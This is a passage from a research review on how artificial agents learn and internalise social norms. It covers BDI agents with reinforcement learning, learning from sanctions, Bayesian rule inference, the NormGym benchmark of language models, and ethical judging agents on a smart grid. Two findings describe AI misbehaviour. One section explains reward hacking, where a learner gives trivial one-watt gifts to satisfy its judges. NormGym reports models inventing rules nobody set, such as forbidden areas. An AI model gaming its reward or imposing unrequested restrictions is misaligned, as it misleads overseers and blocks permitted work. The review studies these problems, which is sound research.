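CSL is unusual in using reinforcement learning to change which norms an agent believes in. Most work that combines BDI with reinforcement learning concerns plans. *Together Is Better!* (Parmiggiani, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2025) reports fewer than 20 papers that integrate the two. Agiollo and Omicini found 98 works, but they counted every kind of machine learning and included agents that only resemble BDI. Of these 98, 62 deal with planning and 50 use language models.

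The most cautious method is to let the agent learn which plan to choose. A programmer could give the coffee robot one plan for the café and another for the vending machine, and the robot would learn from experience which works better at different times of day. Early systems used decision trees to predict whether a plan would succeed, and later ones used Q-learning. Learning only which plan to choose limits what can go wrong, because the agent can only use plans that somebody wrote. The robot cannot learn to push in if every plan for the café includes waiting in line, but it also cannot learn to follow a norm that isn't written into any of its plans.

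Bosello and Ricci use a bolder method, which lets the agent learn the content of a plan. They call a learned plan a *soft plan*. The agent can use it like any other plan, and soft and hand-written plans can trigger each other. In tests on grids of about five by five cells, their agent learned a route in about 1,000 attempts and performed close to optimally after about 5,000. But a soft plan for getting coffee might well include jumping the queue, unless the reward rules discourage it.

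The agent can also check the reward it expects from a soft plan and use a different plan if that reward is too low. *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard with another kind of learning. Its agent accepts a trained model's estimate of whether a place was occupied only if the model's confidence is high. Otherwise, the agent uses hand-written plans or gives no answer.

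*Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) also lets programmers mix hand-written plans with learned policies. Its goals can include conditions that must hold throughout, such as never exceeding a gradient of 5% on the way to a place. A queueing norm could be written the same way, as the goal of reaching the counter without ever passing anyone in line. The norm would then be part of the agent's goal, though someone would still have to write it.

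Parmiggiani and colleagues store the Q-values as beliefs, so a person can read what the agent has learned. A teacher agent can also send the learner a value for a particular action, which the learner then keeps, ignoring its own experience of that action. If this method were applied to norms, a teacher could give pushing in a low value. No number of unpunished violations would raise that value, so the robot would keep queueing long after the fines ended. But it would follow an arbitrary instruction, such as never to use the left-hand door, just as persistently, and it would have no belief that a norm existed.

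Their own example of teaching is not a moral one. It comes from the video game *Among Us*, in which a few impostors secretly try to kill the crew of a space station, and the teacher advises an impostor to kill only when it finds a crew member alone. In the main experiments Parmiggiani and colleagues left the teacher out and varied the make-up of a team of four impostors:

| Team of impostors | Games won |
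|---|---|
| 4 learners | 17.5% |
| 2 learners, 2 BDI agents | 44.4% |
| 1 learner, 3 BDI agents | 55% |
| 4 BDI agents | 52% |

The learners did badly on their own because they avoided killing in front of witnesses, which kept each of them safe but made the team lose. The best mixed team was only three points ahead of the BDI agents. In *Autonomous self-learning agents in 3D virtual worlds*, a student project at the University of Cape Town, Dollie found no observable benefit from adding reinforcement learning to a BDI agent that had to survive in a simulated world. Learning seems to help most where the programmer's plans are poor or missing.

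Newer software makes such combinations easier to build. In *Towards the Integration of Reinforcement Learning into MASPY*, Mellado, Borges and colleagues (2025) added Q-learning and SARSA to MASPY, a BDI framework written in Python. The programmer describes the states, actions and rewards and how each action changes the state, and the framework builds the Q-table. In their example, a robot learns from rewards of +5 and −5 to put two objects in the right boxes.

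*MASPY* (Mellado, Neres and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to agents that search a grid for a target. Each agent trains for 2,000 attempts before the search, too few to learn the best route. During the search, it follows its Q-table until one of the agents finds the target and tells the others. From then on, a hand-written plan calculates the route from the map they have built together. The agents do not update their Q-tables after training, so a norm learned from fines would remain in the tables after the fines stopped.

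### Language models as the reasoning step

Some recent hybrids use a language model for the reasoning. In *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a simulation of how social ties affect people's choices, each agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are written as text. A language model returns an action based on these and the agent's memory and social position. For example, an agent that desires recognition from its family might weigh its income, its past experience and a relative's recommendation when deciding whether to adopt a new technology.

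This fills the gap that CSL leaves to the user, who no longer has to write a formula for how much a family's approval counts against the effort of learning to use a new device. The drawback is that there is no formula to inspect. With CSL's function, a reader can calculate that an aversion of 0.55 becomes 0.75 and object that it is an aversion to the wrong thing. With a language model, the written desires are only part of the input, and the model may act on something it learned in training that isn't on the list. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of such designs, classes the combination of BDI and language models as a research prototype.

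Agiollo and Omicini found no work that uses machine learning to generate a BDI agent's options. They suggest this may be because learned models are unreliable, since a language model could invent irrelevant options. They mention checking an agent's intentions against norms only as a possible future use of machine learning. Generating options is the most important step for internalisation, because that is where a belief that one must queue would become a goal of queueing. CSL agents learn how certain to be about a norm, but a programmer still decides how that certainty affects the agents' desires.

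## Inferring a norm from what others do and punish

An agent cannot internalise a norm that it has not recognised, and people seldom announce their norms. Malle and colleagues point out that signs are rare and that spoken instructions may be rarer still. A robot that starts work in an unfamiliar café has to work out the rules from how customers behave and what they object to. (EMIL-A, which needs to hear someone state a norm, would miss many of them.)

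Researchers have built two kinds of agent that learn norms from what others do and punish. A habit learner adjusts its behaviour in response to punishment without representing any rule. A rule-inferring agent keeps a list of possible rules, uses what it sees to estimate how likely each one is, and takes the likely ones into account when it plans.

### Norms as patterns of sanctioning

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms in a way that suits habit learners. A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. "Conventional" means that people reproduce the pattern because of precedent. The pattern also has to hold among strangers, so two friends' arrangement to take turns paying for dinner does not count. Queueing is a norm on this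 account because customers follow precedent when they object to someone pushing in.

Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition, and this disagreement affects how a newcomer should recognise a norm. If sanctions make something a norm, the newcomer should watch what people punish, but a group where everyone complies offers no punishment to observe. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the pattern includes how people would react to a violation. That may answer the objection to the definition, but a learner still cannot observe those reactions unless someone violates the norm.

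Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on who is standing too close, but could not write down a precise standard. An agent that infers norms from a list of candidate rules would have difficulty learning such a norm, since nobody can state it precisely enough to include it in the list.

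### Learning from punishment

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied habit learners that gathered berries in a grid world. There were 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points, and one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many others, so it could hardly learn which kind was poisonous. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

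In some populations only the poisonous berry was taboo, and in others a harmless berry was taboo as well. The program changed the colour of any agent that ate a taboo berry, and every agent except the offender could see the change. Hitting a marked agent earned 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to leave taboo berries alone. This order makes sense because punishment has to become fairly reliable before avoiding the berries is worthwhile. Leaving aside the poison, an agent with no other berry in reach gains by refusing a taboo one only if the chance of being hit exceeds 4/35, or about 11%.

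Surprisingly, populations with an extra taboo against a harmless berry ate less poison than those with only the useful taboo. In the third and fourth tenths of training they also earned more in total, even though each correct punishment took 20 points from the group. They had more practice at punishing, and they did not go back to firing at random, as some of the other populations did. The later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

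The term "silly rule" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which contrasts such rules with important ones, like speed limits, that directly benefit other people. It gives a different reason why silly rules might be useful, which is that they provide more chances to see whether a group still enforces its rules. In its simulations, groups with many silly rules that placed little burden on members were less likely to collapse when members wrongly came to doubt that others would punish violations.

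The berry study has little to do with recognising norms, however, because the program itself marked the offenders and rewarded agents for hitting them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need no concept of a rule.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had each agent train a neural network on a public record of who punished whom. The network predicts whether the group would punish what the agent now sees. No part of the program classifies behaviour as right or wrong. The agent gets a bonus for punishing when the network predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it does not.

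In one test, 16 agents planted red, green or blue berries. Berries of a given colour grew faster the more of the field that colour filled, so everyone gained if the group settled on one colour. Half the agents preferred to eat red berries and half preferred green. Groups with the network settled on a dominant colour more often than ordinary learners did and earned more on average. But some settled on blue, which nobody preferred. A few agents had happened to plant blue and punish others early on, and the networks amplified the pattern. Leibo and colleagues expect norms to be arbitrary in this way.

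These agents have an intrinsic motive to punish what the group punishes, but none to comply with the norm. They plant the approved colour to avoid being hit, so enforcing the norm is closer to an end in itself for them than following it is. People may also enforce norms without thinking much about rules. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that people find familiar behaviour pleasant and unexpected behaviour unpleasant, and are less friendly to someone who makes them feel bad.

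### Inferring explicit rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, have agents infer the rules themselves. Their setting extends the *Markov game*, in which several agents act at once, their joint actions determine the next state (perhaps with some randomness), and each agent receives its own reward. A *norm-augmented* Markov game adds the following:

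- a set of possible norms, each of which classifies an agent's history of behaviour as compliant (0) or in violation (1)
- for each agent, a starting probability that everyone follows a given norm nearly all the time
- for each agent, an internal cost of breaking a norm it believes in, whether or not anyone punishes it.

An agent's reward at each step is then

R′ = R − the sum over all norms of (P × C × V)

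where R is the ordinary reward, P is the agent's current probability for the norm, C is the internal cost of breaking it, and V is 1 if the agent has just broken it and 0 otherwise.

The subtracted term works like the internal loss in the earlier example of fines, except that it grows with the agent's confidence in the norm. But the designers set C by hand, and it applies to every norm the agent believes in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that learning to care about norms matters less for machines, because we can often design them to want to comply. Their model therefore explains how an agent recognises a norm, but assumes the rest of internalisation.

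Each norm is either a prohibition, such as "don't step onto a cell with an apple on someone else's land", or an obligation with a trigger and a deadline, such as "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps". Planning would be slow if the agent multiplied every cost by a probability, so in one version it ignores a norm until the norm's probability reaches 95% and then treats it as certain.

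Suppose a newcomer watches another agent beside an apple on someone else's land. Taking the apple is worth 1 point and walking past is worth 0. The newcomer gives the prohibition a starting probability of 5% and assumes that breaking it would cost the other agent 1 point internally. It also assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the better option, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the option's value:

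| | Value and probability without the norm | Value and probability with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the apple** | 1, so 73% | 1 − 1 = 0, so 50% |
| **Walks past** | 0, so 27% | 0, so 50% |

The other agent walks past. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the norm is

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 0.089

One observation has raised it from 5% to about 9%. If the agent had taken the apple, the probability would have fallen to 3.5%. Ten agents in a row walking past would bring it to 96%, and the newcomer would start to comply. (The starting probability, the costs and the threshold are those of the published experiments, but the example leaves out future rewards and the small cost of moving.)

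In this example, the newcomer infers the norm from seeing an agent give up something it wanted, without anyone punishing anyone or saying anything. The newcomer therefore has to know what others want. If the regulars at a café all disliked the window seats, a robot that assumed they liked them would wrongly infer a taboo against sitting there.

In the main experiment, one newcomer joined three agents that already followed five norms. Choosing from 68 candidate norms, it learned most of the five within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that model-free learners need. The comparison favours their method because the newcomer started with a model of how the world worked, a full view of that world and a list of norms that included the correct ones, whereas the model-free learners had to start from images.

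The newcomer also inferred norms that did not exist. By the end it had recognised 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. On those figures it held about 13 norms, nine of them false. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, which rarely happened because the cleaner kept the river clean. It also failed to learn one real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so it looked to the newcomer as if farmers had no duty to pay.

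To test whether norms last, the researchers gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived 600. A novice could learn the duties of its role only from the one other agent with the same role. The agents also picked a new sample of norms to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through and gave novices less to learn from.

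When three learners started with no norms to copy, they still converged on some, many of them pointless. "Don't move while facing east" emerged in about 6 of 13 runs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the pointless norms to the internal penalty for violations, which sustains useless norms as well as useful ones. This is a drawback of building agents that value compliance with any norm they detect.

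### NormGym

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether current language models can recognise an unfamiliar norm. The models have read about most real norms, so the researchers invented 50 arbitrary ones, of four types:

- **Access** (12 norms), such as leaving only by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11), such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16), all of them about the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
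- **Allocation** (11), such as seating people by the colour of their shirts.

A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with several scripted agents, at least one of which breaks the norm. A red X appears on any agent that has just broken it. The newcomer has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it writes down what it thinks the norm is. Its final belief is then fixed, and it faces six tests, three in the same café and three in a new layout such as a bank or library. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm. *Joint success* means the newcomer finishes both errands without breaking the norm.

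| | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new layout | Errands completed, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| **Ministral-3-8B** | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| **Qwen3-VL-8B** | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| **GLM-4.6V-Flash** | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| **Llama-3.2-11B** | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
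| **Deep Q-learning, two versions** | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% and 2.0% | 10.7% and 16.0% |
| **Best human result for each norm** | 88% | 88% | 100% |

Companies have released stronger models since, so 55.3% may no longer be the best score a model can reach. The gap between models and people is also smaller than it looks, because the human row gives the best performance on each norm rather than the average. Fifty people took part, each trying two of the 25 norms. Li and colleagues included the human row only to show that people can solve the tasks.

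The models' main difficulty was inferring the norm. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose from 44% to 90.7%. This doesn't show why it complied, since a violation lost it 20 points and an errand earned only 10.

The benchmark's habit learners are deep Q-learners, which use a neural network in place of a table of values. Li and colleagues trained a separate one on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Without penalties, the deep Q-learners finished nearly all their errands in the café and ignored the norm. With penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing else. They had apparently learned that moving was dangerous but not which moves were forbidden, so someone who counted only violations could mistake their waiting for compliance.

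The language models state rules in words, as a rule-inferring agent does, but they responded to evidence more like habit learners. Their beliefs became more accurate mainly after their own violations, less after seeing others sanctioned, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. It saw others make 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but revised the belief only when it was sanctioned itself. Even if the community punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 unpunished violations would be about one in 80 million, so an agent using Bayes' rule would have dropped the belief much earlier. Most human participants said they had learned from watching others, or equally from others' violations and their own.

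The strongest model also shared the tendency to learn too much. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were unsupported additions. For one bent queue, it described the shape correctly and then invented areas that nobody may enter. (GPT-5.6 Sol did this classifying, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying the other agents. In tests of eight norms that the model had mastered, they gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six. On another, it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing. So it can usually tell a norm from a widespread habit, which an agent that only imitated others could not do.

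Finally, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17:

| Training | Joint success, same café |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0% |
| **Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm** | 0% |
| **Choosing a compliant action** | 2.0% |
| **Picking the norm from a list** | 3.9% |
| **Choosing actions and judging others' moves** | 13.7% |

The 13.7% figure represents seven successes in 51 tests, three for each of the 17 norms. Training did teach the separate skills. The model that practised only judging improved at that task from 53%, which is close to chance, to 80%, but it had no joint successes. After every kind of training, the models barely revised their beliefs when they watched other agents. Larger models might gain more, but practising the component tasks did not enable these models to learn from a community.

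### When nobody breaks a norm, and when it lapses

NormGym tested neither situation, because its norms never changed and somebody always broke them while the newcomer was learning. The designs still lead to different predictions.

If everyone complies, a habit learner that joins the group sees no punishment and can discover the norm only by breaking it. Established members may also forget the norm. Once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the neural networks in Vinitsky and colleagues' agents receive no more examples of it and may lose the ability to classify it. When the researchers let the networks keep learning, the group's earnings rose early in training and then fell. They suggest forgetting as one explanation. Another is that stray punishments of cooperative agents taught the networks to disapprove of cooperation. The researchers therefore stopped the networks from learning after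 50 million steps.

Rule inference works better, because each agent that resists a temptation is evidence for the norm. Without temptation, however, a newcomer learns nothing. If nobody wants the apples on a neighbour's land, for example, agents will leave them alone whether or not taking them is prohibited. The language models would probably do badly, since compliant behaviour hardly affected their beliefs.

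If the group instead drops a norm, a habit learner keeps complying for a while, like the Q-learner whose fines have ended. A network that has stopped learning will not pick up the change, so the agent's bonus still favours punishing people for something the group now accepts. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar worry about learners trained on text such as children's stories. Stories only ten years old may contain parenting norms that have gone out of fashion, and a robot that learned from them could help those norms persist.

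A rule-inferring agent notices when others start to take the apples, but the more it has observed before the change, the longer it takes to update. In the worked example, a newcomer that had seen 100 agents walk past would have to see 148 take an apple before its confidence fell below 95%. The published method treats norms as permanent and gives old observations the same weight as new ones. Giving old observations less weight would help the agent adapt faster. Newcomers who arrive after the change have no earlier observations to outweigh, so a population could change its norms through turnover well before its older members revised their beliefs.

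Conduct and sanctions can also give conflicting evidence about a norm. Malle and colleagues note that people sometimes keep demanding that others follow a norm after compliance has begun to decline. An agent that observed only conduct would conclude that the norm was disappearing, while one that observed sanctions would conclude that it was still in force, as it is under Leibo and colleagues' definition. If sanctions also count as evidence, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose, a punished violation could raise the probability of a norm instead of lowering it.

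An abandoned prohibition may be especially hard for the language models in NormGym to unlearn. A model that keeps obeying it receives no sanction that would correct its belief, and it responds little when others break the old rule and nobody objects.

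## Reasoning agents that judge and train a learner

An agent that infers a café's norms learns what other people demand, but not whether they are right to demand it. Some designers therefore give agents a procedure for moral judgment. The procedure takes a situation, a list of actions and a moral theory, and returns the actions that are right according to the theory.

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed such a procedure for BDI agents. A later group in Lyon, including Boissier, used a simplified version to train reinforcement learners.

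### From a situation to a right action

Cointe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moral knowledge. A *theory of the good* contains moral values, such as generosity, and moral rules, such as "lying is bad". A *theory of the right* contains ethical principles for deciding what to do when morals, desires and abilities conflict. Stealing is bad according to most theories of the good, but a starving orphan's theft of an apple may still be acceptable under a theory of the right.

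The agent uses both theories in a four-step process:

1. **Awareness.** The agent forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
2. **Evaluation.** It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. **Goodness.** It works out which actions are moral. For this it needs *value supports*, which link an action in a context to a value (giving to a poor person supports generosity), and moral rules, which attach a verdict such as "moral" or "immoral" to an action or a value.
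4. **Rightness.** It checks every action against every ethical principle, with a yes or no for each. The agent ranks its principles, finds the highest one that any action satisfies, and picks the actions that satisfy it.

The demonstration program is about Robin Hood. He believes that Paul is poor, that Prince John and Peter are rich, and that Marian is unmarried. He wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich. He can also give, tax or wait. Giving is generous, while stealing and taxing are not, and his moral rule approves of generosity to the poor. His highest principle requires an action to be possible, desired and moral. The second gives priority to duty and the third to desire. (He has three more, which don't affect the result.)

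| | Possible, desired and moral | Duty | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give to Paul** | No | Yes | No |
| **Give to Prince John** | No | No | No |
| **Steal from Prince John** | No | No | Yes |
| **Steal from Peter** | No | No | Yes |
| **Court Marian** | No | No | Yes |
| **Wait** | No | No | No |

No action satisfies the first principle, because Robin does not want to give to Paul and no moral rule approves of the things he does want. Only giving to Paul satisfies the second, so that is the right action. If Robin ranked desire above duty, robbing Prince John, robbing Peter and courting Marian would be equally right. The ranking determines which action is right, much as the order of components determines what a BOID agent does.

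Cointe and colleagues' other example comes from Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. A man is hiding in your house from a murderer, who asks you where the man is and threatens to kill you if you don't cooperate. You can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. The agent has three principles: do what some moral rule or desire supports, avoid what any moral rule forbids, and follow the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a bad side effect under certain conditions. The designers judge that lying satisfies only the first principle, telling the truth satisfies the first and third, and refusing satisfies all three, so the agent refuses.

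This example does not test the ranking, because an action that satisfies every principle wins under any ranking. The answers in the table are also debatable. The designers count telling the truth as compatible with double effect, although it gets the man killed. They also count refusing as breaking no rule, although the agent has a rule about preventing murders and the murderer has threatened to commit one if the agent refuses. The procedure at least makes these assumptions explicit, so readers can dispute them.

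In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe and colleagues put the process inside a complete BDI agent that trades shares on a simulated market. The agent then forms its intentions in the usual way from the actions it has judged right. Buying shares in a nuclear power company supports the value of fighting climate change but conflicts with that of promoting renewable energy. The agent groups both values under "environment", so an investor can see that its environmental values conflict, which a single environmental score would hide.

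### Judging someone else

An agent can judge another by running the same four steps and checking whether the other's action is among the right ones. The result depends on whose beliefs and theories the judge uses. In a *blind* judgment, the judge uses only its own. If Little John gives money to Peter and Robin thinks Peter is rich, Robin judges Little John unethical. In a *partially informed* judgment, the judge uses some of the other agent's knowledge. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. If Robin uses those beliefs, he judges Little John ethical. The judge could instead use the other agent's moral rules, as a patient might judge a doctor by the medical code. A *fully informed* judgment uses all of the other agent's beliefs, desires and theories.

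The program labels any action unethical unless the judging agent would have chosen it, so Robin would also condemn Little John for doing nothing. Most people would say that waiting is permissible. The model includes a separate check for whether an action is moral, but it has no degrees of rightness, which Cointe and colleagues list among its limits.

The judge also does not take intent into account when it evaluates an act. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) summarises a psychological theory in which blame depends on whether someone caused a violation, whether they meant to, and why. If Little John had given Peter money as a bribe, the judge's verdict would be the same, unless a programmer had made bribery a separate action.

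### From verdicts to rewards

An agent that reasons with fixed rules cannot adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) therefore use two kinds of agent. *Judging agents* hold the moral rules and evaluate the actions of *learning agents*, which receive these judgments as reward.

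They tested the idea on a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network whose users produce some power themselves and can trade it. A learning agent manages the energy of each building, which is a household, an office or a school. There are four judges, each a BDI agent with one moral value:

- **Security of supply:** it is moral to improve the comfort of the building's occupants.
- **Affordability:** it is immoral to spend too much of the user's budget.
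- **Inclusiveness:** it is moral to make comfort more equal between buildings.
- **Environmental sustainability:** it is moral to limit exchanges with the national grid.

The designers made energy scarce at most time steps so that these values would conflict. A household that takes all it needs leaves less for its neighbours. If it takes less, its occupants are cold, and if it buys from the national grid, it breaks the fourth rule and perhaps the second. At a few steps there is more energy than the households need, so the learners can store some.

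Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques*, give the fullest account of how verdicts become a reward. An action consists of six amounts of energy: how much to consume from the local grid, consume from the battery, store, give away, buy and sell. Each judge labels each amount moral, immoral or neutral. The judge's reward is

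r = moral / (moral + immoral)

or 0.5 if every label is neutral. The learner receives the average over all judges. Suppose a household heats generously during a shortage, and the judges label its six amounts as follows:

| Judge | Moral | Immoral | Neutral | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security of supply** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Affordability** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Inclusiveness** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
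| **Environmental sustainability** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.5** |

An action that all four judges considered morally neutral would also get 0.5, so the learner would receive the same reward for it as for keeping its occupants warm at the neighbours' expense.

The formula also doesn't account for how much energy is involved. One published rule counts giving any amount of energy as support for sustainability, so giving one watt earns as much credit as giving a thousand. Because a judge issues only six labels, its reward can take only 13 values, which gives the learner little indication of whether a small change was an improvement.

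The judges have beliefs, values and moral rules, as in Cointe and colleagues' process, but no ethical principles. Where Cointe and colleagues needed a fourth step to resolve conflicts, Chaput and colleagues take an average, which they acknowledge is too simple. If a hospital is desperately short of power, its need should outweigh the rule against buying from the national grid, but in other situations the rule should take priority, and fixed weights could not easily allow for both.

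### Learning with continuous quantities

The Q-learners in earlier sections chose from a short list of actions, such as queueing or pushing in. A building's agent has to choose how much energy to use. If a programmer listed every whole number of watts from 0 to 1,000, the agent would have 1,001 options for one amount, about a million combinations for two, and about a billion billion for six.

Chaput and colleagues use an algorithm called Q-DSOM, which reduces this to a manageable table. It has two *self-organising maps*, one for states and one for actions. Each map is a set of typical examples, or prototypes, that the algorithm adjusts during training. At each time step the learner does the following:

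1. It observes 11 numbers. Three are private: the charge in its battery, its last level of comfort, and its profit from trading. The other eight are common to all buildings, such as the hour, the energy available and how equal comfort is.
2. It finds the prototype closest to these numbers in the state map, say number 7.
3. It looks up row 7 in its Q-table and chooses an action, say number 3.
4. It takes the six amounts in action prototype 3 and changes them slightly at random, so that it also tries out nearby amounts.
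5. It acts, receives the judges' reward, and corrects its estimate for action 3 in state 7 with the usual Q-learning formula.

Because Q-learning takes later rewards into account, the judges only have to evaluate the present step. A building can learn to accept a lower reward now and buy energy, if this lets it stay comfortable in a later shortage without taking from its neighbours, and nobody has to write a rule about saving for shortages. This is an advantage over Cointe and colleagues' agents, which judge one action at a time and do not plan ahead.

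*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) tested Q-DSOM and the closely related Q-SOM on the same kind of grid, but with mathematical reward functions instead of judges. According to *Chapter 7 Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the conclusion of Chaput's doctoral thesis, both learned better than DDPG and MADDPG, two established algorithms for continuous actions. These tests support the choice of learner but not the use of judges.

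### Adding and removing judges

The experiments with judges used a small grid of 20 households, five offices and a school, and a medium one of 80 households, 19 offices and a school. The buildings' energy needs came from a year of hourly data on real building types in Anchorage, Alaska. At one hour, a household needs 1,007 watts and the school 122,784. If each gets 80% of its need, the household's comfort is 0.99 out of 1 but the school's is 0.89, because the designers made schools less flexible.

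There were seven scenarios, and the researchers ran each set of simulations 20 times for 10,000 steps:

- In four scenarios, only one judge was active.
- In the default scenario, all four were active throughout.
- In the incremental scenario, the judges became active one at a time.
- In the decremental scenario, all four started out active and the researchers switched them off one at a time.

With all four judges, the average reward rose over most of the run, though Chaput and colleagues say it could have risen more. It fell towards the end, mainly because of inclusiveness. They do not know whether the algorithm or the rules caused the fall, but note that inclusiveness had the most rules. The season may also have contributed. If each step is an hour and the data start in January, a run of 10,000 steps ends in late February of the second year, when buildings need more heating.

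In the incremental scenario, the learners learned sustainability and did slightly better on inclusiveness than when they faced all the judges from the start. Chaput and colleagues conclude that learners can adapt when people add rules. That conclusion seems fair, but the effects were modest, and the thesis says that the results "could have been better" and that the rules were perhaps too naive.

They also conclude that the method works with more learners, because average scores on the small and medium grids did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). However, a high p-value is weak evidence that the averages are equal. In the tests with mathematical rewards, the thesis reports that learning seemed to get harder as the number of agents grew, although results were still satisfactory with 50.

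A more basic limitation is that the judges' reward both trains the learners and measures their success. A rising reward shows only that the learners increasingly satisfy the judges. A learner could raise its reward by giving away one watt at a time, without treating its neighbours better. The thesis proposes asking people to compare descriptions of what the machine did and what a person did, and say which is less moral, but nobody had yet done this for the smart grid.

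Chaput and colleagues say little about the decremental scenario, in which rules are removed, because they find adding rules more interesting. Removing rules is the more informative test of internalisation, because an agent that had internalised inclusiveness would keep sharing after the inclusiveness judge was removed, while a Q-learner should eventually stop, like the learner in the fines example.

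But Chaput and colleagues would count that as a success, because they want learners to follow whatever rules people currently endorse. The two aims conflict only if the value has to be in the learner, and here it is in the judges, where people can revise it. The drawback is that the learner's good behaviour depends on the judges continuing to reward it, or on nobody letting it learn without them.

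### Judges that argue

A learner may earn reward in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking or reward gaming. *Argumentation Rewards*, a talk about the next version of the judges, compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Designers therefore need rewards that they can repair easily and that philosophers and users can discuss without reading a mathematical formula.

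*AJAR* (2023) replaced the BDI judges with judges that use argumentation. Each judge has arguments for and against the claim that the learner respected the judge's value, and some of these arguments attack others. The judge finds which arguments apply in the situation and survive attack. According to *Source code for ajar.judgment*, the reward may be 1 if only arguments in favour survive, 0 if only arguments against survive, and a number in between if both kinds do.

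For example, a judge might count "the household gave energy away" in the learner's favour. If learners start making one-watt gifts, the designer can add the argument "the gift was trivial" and let it attack the first one, so that only larger gifts earn credit. A programmer could fix a BDI judge in the same way by raising its threshold from "above zero", and the thesis accepts that the two approaches can in theory express the same things. It favours argumentation because outsiders can more easily follow a diagram of arguments. An argumentation judge can also have as many arguments as it needs, whereas the BDI judges had to issue exactly six labels, so its reward can respond to smaller improvements.

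AJAR still combines the judges' results into a single number. Alcaraz, who restates the framework for a single learner, adds the ordinary reward for the task to the mix. In the original smart grid there was no separate task reward, since keeping the occupants comfortable was itself one of the moral values. Once the task has its own reward, a designer has to decide how much task success can make up for a moral failing. (Other designers write such a trade-off directly into the reward, or put limits on what the learner may do.)

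### Dilemmas and users' preferences

In the third version of the system, described in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* by Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, the learner keeps a separate estimate for each moral value instead of averaging, and asks a person when it cannot satisfy every value. The thesis describes three stages.

First, the learner explores different parts of the range of actions, so that it has several good candidates for each situation and has tried them about equally often.

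Second, it looks for dilemmas. It discards any action if another is at least as good for every value and better for one. For each value, it then scores each remaining action from 0 to 1 by comparing the action's estimate with what the estimate would be if the action had always earned the maximum reward. If some action meets the minimum score the user has set for each value, the learner takes it. Otherwise the situation is a dilemma.

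Third, the user settles the dilemma by choosing an action, then defines the *context* in which that choice should hold by giving a range for each observation. For example, the context might be between six and ten in the evening, with little energy available. The learner makes the same choice whenever it meets a dilemma in that context.

Suppose a household has two candidate actions in a shortage:

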